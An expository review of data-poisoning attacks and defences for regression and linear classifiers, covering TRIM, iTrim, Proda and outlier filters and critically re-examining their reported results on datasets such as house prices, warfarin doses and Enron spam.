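The experiments compared TRIM with Huber's loss, RANSAC, a robust regression method that Chen, Caramanis and Mannor published in 2013, and RONI ("Reject On Negative Impact"), a defence from spam filtering. RONI trains the model with and without a given point and rejects the point if including it worsens performance on a small validation sample, here 50 points, some of which may be poisoned. It can catch an email that contains the whole dictionary, because one such email does noticeable harm, but it is much less suited to a regression attack in which a hundred points each do a little harm.

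The comparison used the best of five cut-offs for Huber's loss, five sample sizes for RANSAC, and nine settings for the method of Chen and colleagues, rather than default settings. RANSAC also used the true number of poisoned points to decide whether to accept a model.

### The results and the headline factors

The researchers give the most detail for ridge regression on house prices, where OptP raised the error to 60 times the clean baseline. They report the errors of Huber's loss and RONI as multiples of the undefended error. The table converts these to multiples of the clean baseline, assuming all the figures refer to the same case.

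| Defence | Error as a multiple of the clean baseline | Damage undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 0% |
| Huber's loss | about 198 | −232% |
| RONI | 71.1 | −18% |
| RANSAC | 4.7 | 94% |
| TRIM | at most 1.01 | over 99.9% |

TRIM removed nearly all of the damage, while Huber's loss and RONI made it worse. In their introduction, Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM's error was lower than that of Huber's loss by a factor of 1,295, RANSAC's by 75 and RONI's by 71. The factor for RONI matches the table, but the other two must come from cases in which Huber's loss and RANSAC did far worse than here. Each factor therefore reflects that defence's worst result against TRIM, although RANSAC undid 94% of the damage in the case above.

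Reporting errors as multiples also makes it hard to see how large they are. The largest error in the tables for LASSO on house prices is 0.369, and the researchers say that their attacks raised error by up to 155.7 times. If both figures describe the same case, the clean error was about 0.0024, and the typical error, calculated by taking square roots, grew from 5% of the price range to 61%. The poisoned model did worse than guessing the middle of the range for every house, which gives an error of at most 0.25. Anyone who compared its predictions with a few genuine sales would notice. The attack is a severe test of how much damage a defence can undo, but it doesn't show how well TRIM works against an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

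The attack had less effect on the loan data, so TRIM had less damage to undo. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the best version raised LASSO's error to 0.038, compared with 0.027 for the baseline attack. Jagielski and colleagues explain that the loan data do not fit a straight line well, so the error was already high without poisoning and poisoned points could not lie as far outside the normal scatter.

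For LASSO on house prices, TRIM's error was 6.42% below the clean baseline. TRIM keeps exactly n points, so removing all the poison would have left the clean training set and given the baseline error. The lower error suggests that TRIM kept some harmless poisoned points and discarded the same number of genuine ones, perhaps unusual houses that had been distorting the fit.

The main result, an error within 1% of the clean baseline, is stated for all attacks, models and datasets in the summary of the experiments, but only for "most of our experiments" in the discussion of the bound. The defences were compared only against OptP, although StatP had done more damage to LASSO on the loan data.

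### Whether the poison consisted of inliers

Jagielski and colleagues say the older methods failed because the poisoned points were inliers, with a distribution similar to that of the training data. TRIM's success counts against this explanation, because TRIM discards the points with the largest residuals and could succeed only if most of the harmful points lay far from the relationship in the clean data.

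The way the attacks are built also supports this. StatP draws points from a normal distribution with the right mean and covariance, but then rounds every feature to 0 or 1, which changes both. Suppose a dataset has 25 neighbourhoods, each with 4% of the houses. Each neighbourhood's column has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a normal draw exceeds 0.5, and rounds to 1, less than 1% of the time. If the attack rounds each column separately, as its description suggests, nearly four in five poisoned houses are in no neighbourhood, and a simple check for impossible records would find them.

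The prices are just as suspicious. When a dataset is scaled to run from 0 to 1, normally only the cheapest house has a price of exactly 0 and only the most expensive a price of exactly 1. StatP adds about 117 houses at these two values to a training set of 467 at a poisoning rate of 20%. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, say more generally that defences which reject extreme values can detect both of the 2018 attacks. The poisoned points are inliers only in the sense that every value falls within the permitted range.

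The failure of Huber's loss is better explained by extreme features. Huber's loss limits the effect of large residuals, but points with extreme feature values can still distort the fit, and the attack pushes feature values to the edge of their range. With so few records per feature, there are also few genuine points to counteract the poisoned ones. Huber's loss did better in the later test on 26 datasets, so its result here does not show that the method fails in general.

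RANSAC had a different problem, because it needs at least one sample without poison. The researchers tried sample sizes from 25 up to the number of clean points. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a sample of 25 is clean about once in 265 draws, but 25 houses cannot determine 275 coefficients without the ridge penalty. With 467 clean points, the next sample size would be about 136, and a sample that large would be clean less than once in ten trillion draws.

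### Why the method of Chen and colleagues failed

The fourth rival did so badly that the researchers left it out of their graphs. Its error was up to 63,087 times that of the undefended model. The cause lies in its assumptions about the clean data, and the formula for least squares shows why:

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the table of features and y the list of responses. Chen and colleagues assume that XᵀX is the identity matrix, meaning that the features are uncorrelated and have a fixed scale. The formula then reduces to β = Xᵀy, so each coefficient is a simple product of one feature's column with the responses. The method computes these products in a way that resists outliers and keeps the features with the largest ones.

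With correlated features, the shortcut fails even without poison. If two features on the required scale have a correlation of 0.9 and the response equals the first feature, the correct coefficients are 1 and 0, but the products are 1 and 0.9. A house that is high on both features then gets a prediction almost twice the correct value. Real houses have dozens of correlated features, such as floor area and number of rooms, and the errors add up.

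Jagielski and colleagues corrected the scale of the features but not their correlations, which would have required a robust way to invert a matrix. The same method also did poorly in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017), where its errors on simulated data with correlated features were orders of magnitude larger than those of the alternatives. Its poor performance in both tests is weak evidence about robust regression under attack, because even the clean data violated the method's assumptions.

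### A less conspicuous attack

OptP's damage is calculated as if the victim trains on every point. An attacker who expected TRIM would look for points that survive the trimming, but the 2018 experiments include no such attack. On house prices with no defence, OptP prepared on substitute data raised LASSO's error 78% further than OptP prepared on the real training set, so the version with full access was not the worst attack on the undefended model either.

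Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed an attack that avoids large residuals. Their attacker maximises

w × damage − (1 − w) × risk of detection,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The risk is lowest when the poisoned points lie one typical residual above or below the regression line for the clean data, in the middle of the ordinary scatter. At w = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and at w = 0.1 mostly about staying hidden. He does not know which defence he will face.

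TRIM, Huber's loss and other defences were tested on datasets covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. At w = 0.1, most of the defences gave a higher test error than no defence. TRIM always discards p points, so when the poisoned points look ordinary, it discards genuine points with large residuals instead. The poisoned points stay in and make up a larger share of the remaining points near the line.

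The hidden attack also does less damage to an undefended model, so a defence that makes the model worse here may be adding to a modest error. TRIM and similar defences generally did well when the poison share was low. They start to fail when there is enough poison to pull the model so far that the clean points have larger residuals than the poisoned ones. In a simulated example, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points and filtered them out at 20% poison, but began to miss some at around 24%. The 2018 experiments did not go above 20%.

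Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed their own defence, BayesClean. It estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are and rejects points that fall too far from them, so it doesn't require a value for p. It beat most of the other defences when the poison share exceeded roughly 20–30%, but was only competitive with them at low shares or against attacks that weren't designed to evade detection.

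Liu and colleagues argue that a defender who doesn't know p needs only a lower bound on the number of clean points, because an attacker who adds fewer points than expected has used only part of his budget. Their guarantee still holds in that case, but trimming then removes genuine points. The tests on 26 datasets measure how much a wrong value of p degrades the results.

### Two related defences

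A year before TRIM, Liu and colleagues used the same trimming loop, and three of them also worked on the 2018 TRIM paper. Their method assumes that a dataset's many features reflect a few underlying dimensions. It recovers those dimensions with a trimmed fit, in case the attacker has tried to distort them, then expresses the data in those dimensions and runs a trimmed regression.

Their only real dataset came from the web traffic of a large company. Each record described an internet domain with 91 features, such as its age and the number of computers that had contacted it, and the model scored how likely the domain was to be malicious. They trained on three months of data and tested on a fourth. Ordinary ridge regression became much less accurate once there were more than 4,000 poisoned records, while their method stayed almost perfectly accurate until there were more than 10,000.

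The paper describes 10,000 poisoned points as 55% of a dataset of 18,000. If the 18,000 includes the poisoned points, they outnumbered the clean ones, and no estimator can withstand the worst attack of that size. The 18,000 may instead count only clean points, in which case 36% of the combined data was poisoned. The experiment used the attack by Xiao and colleagues, which does not account for trimming, although the paper's threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence.

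Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, present a defence called Proda as a significant improvement on TRIM. It resembles RANSAC. Proda draws many random groups of g points and fits a model to each group. For each model it takes the n points closest to the fit and refits on those. It returns the set of n points with the lowest error. To make it nearly certain that at least one group contains no poison, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, it needs

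B = ln(10⁻⁵) / ln(1 − (1 − ε)ᵍ)

groups, where ε is the poison share. For ε = 20% and g = 50, B is about 807,000.

The tests on house prices, loans, warfarin doses and bicycle hire do not show that Proda is more accurate than TRIM. TRIM had the lower error on three of the datasets until g became large, and the two were almost identical on the fourth. The errors are also hard to interpret. On the bicycle data, the clean error was 0.015 and the error after Proda was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, an improvement that no defence could produce on ordinary test data. Wen and colleagues appear to have measured the error on the points that each defence kept, and a defence that keeps the best-fitting points will always do well on that measure.

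Proda's advantage is a fixed limit on its running time. The number of groups it uses is known in advance, whereas TRIM could in theory work through a very large number of subsets. In practice, TRIM took 0.021 seconds on average, while the researchers calculated that Proda would need 807 seconds with groups of 50. They also reduced the datasets to between three and eight features for these tests to limit the computation. Each group must contain more points than there are features, so with all 275 house-price features and a poison share of 20%, Proda would need about 6 × 10²⁷ groups.

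## TRIM on 26 datasets when the poison ratio is unknown

The 2018 experiments gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Nicolas Müller, Daniel Kowatsch and Konstantin Böttinger object that a real defender does not know this number and may not even know whether an attack has happened. They argue that a practical defence should not depend much on guessing the poison ratio correctly and should not spoil a clean dataset. Their defence, iTrim, estimates the ratio from the data.

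Some defenders who don't know the poison ratio can still set an upper limit on it. Wen and colleagues suggest treating every point in a new batch of outside data as potentially malicious, which makes the size of the batch the limit. If that is impossible, they assume 20%. The warfarin dataset came from 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7% of the records each on average, so one dishonest contributor could control roughly that much. A defender who scrapes data from the web has no such limit.

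### A label-flipping attack

Müller and colleagues found that StatP, the simpler attack from 2018, hardly affects nonlinear models. With 10% poison, a neural network's mean squared error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055. They explain that StatP's extreme feature values lie where there are few genuine points, so a flexible model can fit the poison without changing its predictions elsewhere.

The paper's own attack, Flip, keeps realistic features and changes only the response. The attacker knows nothing about the model and has access only to data similar to the training set, not to the training set itself. He picks records whose response is near one end of the permitted range and changes it to the value at the other end. For example, a patient who needs a very low dose of warfarin is recorded as needing the highest dose allowed. Genuine patients with similar features need low doses, so even a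 flexible model has to fit conflicting doses for similar patients.

### What a wrong ratio costs

Müller and colleagues used Flip to poison the warfarin, loan and house-price data at a ratio of 4%. They then ran TRIM with assumed ratios from 0% to 10% in steps of two percentage points and measured the error on clean test data. The average error was lowest when the assumed ratio was correct and rose when it was too low or too high.

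This version of TRIM keeps N/(1 + α̂) of the N training points, where α̂ is the assumed ratio of poisoned to clean points. The table shows the best TRIM could do with 1,000 clean and 40 poisoned points if it ranked every poisoned point as more suspicious than every clean one.

| Assumed ratio | Points removed | Poisoned points left | Clean points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
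| 4% | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 59 | 0 | 19 |
| 8% | 77 | 0 | 37 |
| 10% | 95 | 0 | 55 |

Losing 55 of 1,000 clean points at random would do little harm to most models. But once TRIM has removed the poison, it removes the most unusual genuine cases, so the model learns from a narrower population than the one it will be used on.

This result casts doubt on the advice to assume 20% when the ratio is unknown. Wen and colleagues write that the main drawback of overestimating the ratio in their own defence, Proda, is a longer running time, because the points it keeps should still represent the clean data. But Proda, like TRIM, keeps only the best-fitting points. If it assumes that 20% of an unpoisoned dataset is poison, it discards the worst-fitting fifth of the genuine records.

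### Why cross-validation doesn't find the ratio

Practitioners usually choose a setting by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Here the held-out data come from the same contaminated collection, so they also contain poisoned points. A model that has learned from the poison predicts these points better than a clean model does, which biases the comparison in its favour.

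Suppose a validation set has 100 genuine and 4 poisoned points. A model trained on perfectly cleaned data has an average squared error of 0.003 on the genuine points and 0.50 on the poisoned ones, for a total of 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3. An undefended model has errors of 0.006 and 0.40, for a total of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Cross-validation selects the undefended model, although its error on genuine points is twice as high.

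A small trusted dataset would solve this problem. DUTI, a defence that uses such data, looks for the training points that most affect the error on the trusted records. In tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, it did well on most datasets but poorly on Boston house prices, where it had only eight trusted records.

### How iTrim estimates the ratio

iTrim uses the training loss instead of a validation error. The defender supplies a maximum ratio, the number of ratios to try, r, and a threshold, t.

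1. Run TRIM at r evenly spaced ratios from 0 to the maximum.
2. After each run, record the training loss on the points that TRIM kept.
3. Find the first ratio at which the loss differs from the previous one by less than t.
4. Run TRIM at that ratio and train on what remains.

The method looks for the assumed poison ratio at which the loss stops falling steeply. Raising the assumed ratio first removes poisoned points, which have very large errors, so the loss drops quickly. Once they are gone, TRIM can remove only genuine points, whose errors are much smaller, and the loss levels off. On warfarin data with 4% poison, Müller and colleagues found that the loss fell by several orders of magnitude between assumed ratios of 0% and 4%, then hardly changed. The test error was also lowest at 4%.

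As printed, the rule overshoots because it detects that the loss has levelled off only after trying a ratio that is already too high, and then returns that ratio instead of the previous one. The experiments used a maximum of 14% and six runs, so the ratios tried were 0%, 2.8%, 5.6%, 8.4%, 11.2% and 14%. The next table shows which of these the rule would return if the loss fell by more than t whenever poison was removed and by less than t otherwise. It also shows the fewest clean points, out of 1,000, that iTrim and TRIM with a fixed setting of 14% could discard.

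| True ratio | Ratio iTrim returns | Clean points lost, iTrim | Clean points lost, TRIM at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 27 | 123 |
| 2% | 5.6% | 34 | 105 |
| 4% | 8.4% | 41 | 88 |
| 6% | 11.2% | 47 | 70 |
| 8% | 11.2% | 29 | 53 |
| 10% | 14% | 35 | 35 |

iTrim therefore overestimates the ratio too, but usually by less. It also removes some clean data when there has been no attack, contrary to the second of the requirements.

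The defender can raise the maximum poison ratio without affecting the result only if he also increases the number of runs, although Müller and colleagues say he can set it as high as he likes. With a maximum of 50% and six runs, the ratios tested are ten percentage points apart. For a true ratio of 2%, the rule would return 20% and delete at least 150 of 1,000 clean points.

### The experiment on 26 datasets

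The 26 datasets are the three from the 2018 study, eight from a collection of imbalanced regression problems and 15 from KEEL, a public repository. Each has between 2 and 248 features and at least 1,000 records, and the researchers sampled 10,000 records from any dataset with more than that. They gave the attacker a quarter of each dataset as substitute data and used 60% for training and 15% for testing.

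The 26 datasets are somewhat less varied than they appear. "Mortgage" and "treasury" both have 1,049 records and 15 features, and two other pairs also have matching record counts. The datasets in each pair may well contain the same records with different variables to predict.

The researchers trained seven kinds of model at six poison ratios, from 0% to 10%. Four were linear: ridge regression, LASSO, the elastic net (which combines their two penalties) and regression with Huber's loss. The other three were nonlinear: a neural network, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression. Testing two defences on 26 datasets required 26 × 6 × 7 × 2 = 2,184 experiments. Each combination was run only once, so the study can't show how much chance affects any single result.

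Without a defence, 4% poison roughly doubled the mean squared error of most models. Huber's loss and support vector regression were more robust, though Müller adds in his doctoral thesis, *Integrity and Correctness of Machine Learning Data* (2022), that the error of support vector regression still rose by about 250% at 10% poison.

To compare the defences, the researchers set both TRIM's assumed ratio and iTrim's maximum to 14%, imitating a cautious defender who would rather overestimate the ratio than underestimate it. iTrim's median test error over the seven models was lower than TRIM's throughout. The difference was largest below a ratio of about 8% and shrank as the ratio rose. This pattern is expected from the last table, because iTrim's estimate approaches 14% as the true ratio approaches 10%.

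The comparison shows that estimating the ratio can be better than a fixed guess that is always too high. It provides less evidence about a fixed guess that is sometimes right, such as 6%, and none about a true ratio above 14%, where neither defence could remove all the poison. iTrim took about 1.6 minutes per dataset on six processor cores, which is negligible if the data took months to collect.

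### Warfarin with 2% poison

Müller and colleagues report the warfarin results in more detail. They added 2% poison, about 66 false records for about 3,300 training records, which is roughly what an average contributor supplied. The errors below are mean absolute errors, the average distance between the predicted and the correct dose, and damage undone is calculated from them.

| Model | Clean | Poisoned | With iTrim | Damage undone |
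|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 100% |
| Huber's loss | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 | 83% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 | 100% |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 | 100% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 | 108% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 | 99% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 | 80% |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 | 99% |

By the medians, iTrim removed (11.07 − 8.51)/(11.07 − 8.49), or 99%, of the error that poisoning added. With support vector regression, a fifth of the added error remained. The 83% for Huber's loss means little because poisoning had added almost no error.

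These results are strong, but they compare iTrim only with no defence. They don't show whether TRIM at 14%, or at a lower guess, would have done nearly as well on the same data.

The study also counts **acceptable doses**, meaning predictions within 20% of the dose the patient needs. For someone who needs 30 mg a week, anything from 24 to 36 mg is acceptable. A 10 mg error is acceptable for a patient who needs 60 mg but not for one who needs 20 mg, whereas mean absolute error treats the two alike. This is useful for a drug with a narrow margin between too little, which allows clots, and too much, which causes bleeding. But the measure counts an error of 21% the same as one of 200%, and an overdose the same as an underdose.

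The median reduction in the number of acceptable doses, relative to the clean model, was 21% after poisoning and zero with iTrim. The elastic net's figures are consistent with 367 acceptable doses before the attack, 289 after it and 370 with iTrim, among about 829 test patients. If these counts are right, even the clean model gave fewer than half of the patients an acceptable dose, and one percentage point in this measure is about four patients.

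### Huber's loss without a defence

The error of regression with Huber's loss rose from 8.40 to 8.46 with no defence. The higher figure is still below the error of five of the seven models after iTrim had cleaned their data. In the 2018 study, however, the house-price model's error with Huber's loss was more than three times its undefended error.

Huber's loss limits the pull of large residuals, which helps against Flip because Flip gives points ordinary features and a very wrong response. The loss gives little protection against the extreme features that the 2018 attack also used. The warfarin experiment also had about 19 training records per feature, far more than the 2018 house-price experiment.

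A ranking of defences from either study therefore applies to the attack that study used and may not hold for others. Huber's loss did poorly on three of four datasets in the 2026 tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, which used a third kind of attack.

Müller's practical objection to simply relying on Huber's loss is that someone has to choose the cut-off beyond which it limits a point's influence, and the data available for choosing it may be poisoned. The objection is fair in principle, but in the experiments the researchers chose each model's settings by cross-validation on the poisoned training data, and Huber's loss still did very well. If the cut-off was among those settings, choosing it on poisoned data did no visible harm here. iTrim has a comparable setting, the threshold t.

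### The threshold and the shape of the loss

Müller and colleagues chose t = 0.001 after looking at results on the same 26 datasets they used to evaluate iTrim. This gives iTrim an advantage, though probably a small one, since a single number can't be fitted very closely to 26 datasets. Müller points out that they used the same value everywhere because a real defender could not tune it to their own data. A test on datasets that played no part in the choice would have shown how large the advantage is.

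They also report that any threshold from 0.0001 to 0.05 works about equally well. The upper end of this range is hard to reconcile with the ratios they tried. All responses lie between 0 and 1, so if the predictions do too, no squared error can exceed 1. Moving from one ratio to the next removes less than 2.8% of the points, which can lower the average squared error by at most about 0.028. With a threshold of 0.05, the search would therefore always stop at 2.8%, even when the true ratio was 10%. The claim would make sense if they had checked it with larger steps between ratios.

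The attack matters more than the choice of datasets. Flip produces very large errors, which make the bend easy to see. Like StatP, it also adds many responses at exactly the highest or lowest permitted value, so simply counting these values might reveal it. The researchers did not test iTrim against an attacker who knew how it worked.

There are several situations in which the loss should not be expected to bend sharply at the true ratio:

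- **Moderate poison.** Most models in the study had an average squared error of about 0.003 on clean data. At that level, a step of 2.8 percentage points lowers the loss by more than 0.001 only if the removed points have an average squared error of about 0.04 or more, ignoring the effect of refitting. That corresponds to being wrong by a fifth of the whole response range. Poison that stays closer to the model's predictions need not trigger any further search.
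- **Noisy clean data.** If genuine residuals follow a normal distribution with a typical size of 11% of the range, removing the largest ones lowers the loss by about 0.0019 in the first step, 0.0011 in the second and 0.0009 in the third. iTrim would then settle on 8.4% and discard nearly 8% of a dataset with no poison in it. Heavier tails could make this worse.
- **Genuine minorities.** If 5% of patients have a rare genotype and respond very differently to the drug, removing them could produce the same steep drop and levelling off as removing poison. The training loss alone cannot distinguish the two.
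- **Poison that captures the fit.** If the poison has pulled the model so far that TRIM removes genuine points first, the loss may still fall and level off, but the bend no longer marks the amount of poison.

TRIM's random starting points add a further complication, because a lucky or unlucky start may change the loss by more than the threshold.

### Later tests

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues cite the iTrim paper but did not include iTrim in their 2026 comparison, so their results bear on it only indirectly.

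On their four real datasets, they set TRIM to reject 40% of the training points at every poison level, because their attacks poisoned up to 45% of the points. Part of TRIM's poor performance there may therefore come from over-trimming, which can easily make a defence do worse than no defence when few points are poisoned. At the lowest poison level above zero, 252 of the 3,361 points in the loan training set were poisoned. TRIM rejected about 1,344 points, so at least 1,092 of them were genuine, more than a third of all the clean data.

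A version of TRIM that estimates the poison ratio might have avoided much of this loss. The attacker in these tests could place poison within the ordinary scatter of the data, where removing it hardly changes the training loss. On data with little noise, iTrim would probably stop early, keeping most of the genuine points but also most of the poison. It might then perform about as well as an undefended model, which outperformed most of the tested defences against the stealthiest attacks.

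## Outlier filters against attacks built to pass them

TRIM ranks training points by how badly the current model fits them. Many filters for classification use simpler rules, such as removing points far from the centre of their class, and an attacker who knows the rule can look for harmful points that pass it. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculated how much damage such points could do on a given dataset. A year later, the same researchers built attacks that got past five common filters.

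### The sphere and slab filters

Both filters start from the centre of each class, which is the average of its points' features. Let x be a point's features, μ the centre of the class on its label and μ′ the centre of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a point only if it lies within a distance r of its centre:

‖x − μ‖ ≤ r.

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres. It keeps a point if

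|(x − μ) · (μ − μ′)| ≤ s.

Suppose that spam and ordinary email differ on average only in how often they contain "free" and "meeting". The slab filter then uses only the counts of those two words, so it accepts an email labelled spam that repeats "banana" two hundred times. The sphere filter rejects that email, but it may accept an email labelled spam that contains "meeting" five times, because genuine spam varies just as much across thousands of other words. The slab filter is better at catching this second email. In the 2017 experiments, a point had to pass both filters.

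### An upper limit on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues considered a defender who filters the data and then trains a linear classifier by minimising its hinge loss. A point's hinge loss is zero if the model classifies it correctly by a wide enough margin, and it rises linearly as the point moves towards and past the decision boundary. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is at least as high as the error rate.

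The trained model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned points together, so its total is no higher than that of any other model θ. Every poisoned point that affects training has passed the filter, so θ's loss on it cannot exceed θ's worst loss on any point the filter accepts. Since losses are never negative, a poison ratio of α gives

clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + α × worst loss of θ on an accepted point.

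This holds for every θ, so the researchers look for the θ that minimises the right-hand side. If some model has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of at most 0.1 on any point the filter would accept, then at a poison ratio of 30% no attack can push the clean loss above 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.06. The limit is low when one model can fit both the clean data and every point the filter would accept.

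The search repeatedly finds the accepted point that the current model fits worst and adjusts the model to fit it better. The points it finds also form an attack, so the method produces both a limit on the damage and an actual attack to compare with it. For ordinary numerical features, the attack does almost as much damage as the limit allows when the dataset is large.

The limit depends on two approximations. One is that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on test data, which requires enough data and suitable regularisation. The other is that removing clean points makes little difference, because the calculation treats the defender as training on all of them. This is a substantial assumption, since the thresholds in the researchers' illustrations each exclude 30% of the clean data. The loss must also be convex, which rules out neural networks. Because the calculation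 needs the clean data, it can help someone choose a filter but cannot certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

### Tight for images, loose for text

The researchers first gave the filter the true class centres, which no real defender would know. They tested it on telling handwritten 1s from 7s in a subset of MNIST, and dogs from fish in the Dogfish dataset. At a poison ratio of 30%, the calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10% respectively, and no attack they ran pushed the error above 4%. In both tasks, the classes are far apart compared with how far the filter lets points lie from their class centre, so a model can fit any poison that passes the filter without misclassifying many genuine images.

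The results for text were less reassuring, with a wide gap between the limit and what the attack achieved for both the Enron emails and a collection of film reviews from the website IMDB. Word counts are whole numbers, but the calculation of the limit allowed fractions, such as 0.3 of a word, so the limit was probably too high. The attack had to use whole numbers, and it was probably too weak because the software could find only approximately the worst ones.

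On IMDB, adding 3% poison, or 750 reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter knew the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's 89,527 features, most of which have little to do with whether a review is favourable. Each irrelevant word spreads out the genuine reviews, so the sphere has to be larger, but it does not move the two classes further apart.

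### When the poison moves the centres

A real defender has to calculate the centres from the contaminated data. At a poison ratio of 30%, an attack designed for this raised the error from 1% to 40% on the handwritten digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The 7% limit for the digits no longer applied, because it assumed a filter that the attacker could not influence. A large cluster of poison shifts the centre of its class, which rotates the line between the centres and the slab along with it. Points far outside the original slab can then pass the slab filter, and the sphere filter alone doesn't exclude enough of them.

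At poison ratios of up to 5%, the poison could not shift the centres far enough, and the calculated limits stayed low for both image tasks. These limits are less rigorous than those for a fixed filter because part of the calculation uses random search.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes an intermediate case, in which the defender sets up the filter on an initial clean dataset and the attacker knows the resulting rule but cannot change it. The attacker therefore cannot rotate the slab, but the IMDB classifier would still have failed, as it did even when the filter used the true centres.

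### Five filters against three new attacks

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested these two filters and three others. The five differ in how they score each point.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance to centre (the sphere filter) | Distance from the centre of the point's class |
| Slab | Distance from that centre along the line between the two centres |
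| Loss | The point's loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison |
| SVD (singular value decomposition) | How far the point lies outside the main directions of the data, which together account for 95% of its total squared size |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training point |

The loss filter resembles a single round of TRIM that starts from a model fitted to the whole dataset.

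Koh and colleagues used the Enron protocol for all the datasets. A white-box attacker who also saw the test set could add up to 3% poison, and the defender removed 5% of each class. An attack counted as successful only if it got past every filter.

On Enron, the defender removed about 213 emails, enough to have included all 124 poisoned ones. The filters failed mainly because they ranked clean emails as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

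The separate quota for each class also helped the attacker a little. About 30% of the clean emails, or 1,241, are spam. One of the three attacks divides the poison between the classes in inverse proportion to their size, which puts about 87 poisoned emails in the spam class. The defender removes 5% of the 1,328 emails in that class, or 66, so at least 21 poisoned emails survive even a perfect ranking. If the attacker labelled all 124 poisoned emails as spam, at least 56 would survive. But 21 is only 0.5% of the number of clean emails, so a better ranking would have removed most of the poison from the attack that splits it between the classes.

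### Results on four datasets

The last column of the table gives the error under the strongest attack on each dataset, with whichever filter limited it best.

| Dataset | Training points | Test points | Features | Clean error | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 | 0.7% | Little changed |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 600 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | 1,035 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
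| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |

On Enron, the number of misclassified test emails rose from about 30 to about 245. If the test emails contain the same proportion of spam as the training emails, a program that let everything through would have an error of about 30%, so the poisoned spam filter was not much better than none. With a third as much poison, a ratio of 1%, one of the attacks still raised the error to 13%. In a further test on all ten MNIST digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the distance filter.

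Every change to the poison changes the trained model, and the three attacks differ mainly in how they handle this. The influence attack improves the poisoned points step by step, estimating the effect of each step on the model. The KKT and min-max attacks first choose a bad model that still fits the clean data fairly well, then look for poison that will lead training towards it. On Enron, KKT reached an error of 22.5% and min-max 23.7%, compared with 18.3% for the influence attack under the same conditions. To reach an error of 17%, the KKT attack took 27 seconds on two processor cores, and the influence attack took nearly five hours.

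The older attacks were much less effective than the new ones. A standard gradient attack, adapted to pass the distance and slab filters, could not push the error on Enron above 10%. The 2017 attack reached only 10.0% against the loss filter, even with some of the new improvements. An attack that only copied examples and changed their labels was also far less effective. These attacks failed by the standard of Koh and colleagues, but an error of 10% is still more than three times the clean baseline.

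The distance filter was essential, because without it an attacker can change the model at will with a few very distant points. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset, and the loss filter did the same on Enron. The SVD and nearest-neighbour filters contributed almost nothing, and the influence attack would have worked just as well without them.

### Why 3% of the data can add 21 points of error

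The damage would be much smaller if the defender could train by directly minimising the number of misclassified points. Suppose the best clean model misclassifies a fraction e of the n clean points. It makes at most αn more errors on the poison. The trained model makes no more errors than that in total, so its error on the clean points is at most e + α. With e and α both at 3%, this is 6% rather than 24%.

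Minimising the error count directly is computationally hard, so classifiers are trained to minimise a smoother substitute such as the hinge loss. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so a poisoned point far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can add as much loss as dozens of ordinary mistakes. Training then reduces the loss on the poisoned points at the expense of errors on genuine emails. Koh and colleagues suggest that a loss with an upper limit might be more robust, but they note that it would be harder to minimise and that an attacker might steer training towards a poor solution.

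They also suspect that datasets are easier to attack when they have many features and the classes overlap. Enron has about 0.8 training points per feature and Dogfish about 0.9, yet Enron was far more vulnerable, so the number of features cannot fully explain the difference. Such differences make it hard to judge a filter from one dataset. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller and colleagues dismissed the sphere and slab filters as not viable because both fail on IMDB, although they protected the handwritten digits from small amounts of poison.

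### Why clustered poison looks normal

An anomaly detector works well against faults that occur independently, because one broken sensor rarely produces the same strange reading as another. But an attacker can place poisoned points close together, so that each makes the others look less unusual.

The effect is clearest with the nearest-neighbour filter. If a dozen poisoned emails are almost identical, the five nearest neighbours of each are other poisoned emails, so each email's score is close to zero however far the group lies from genuine email. With the SVD filter, a tight group can account for enough of the data's variation to determine one of the main directions. With the loss filter, a tight group has more influence on training, because fitting a hundred points in the same place lowers the total loss much more than fitting one isolated point. Once the model has fitted them, their loss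 is low and the filter does not remove them.

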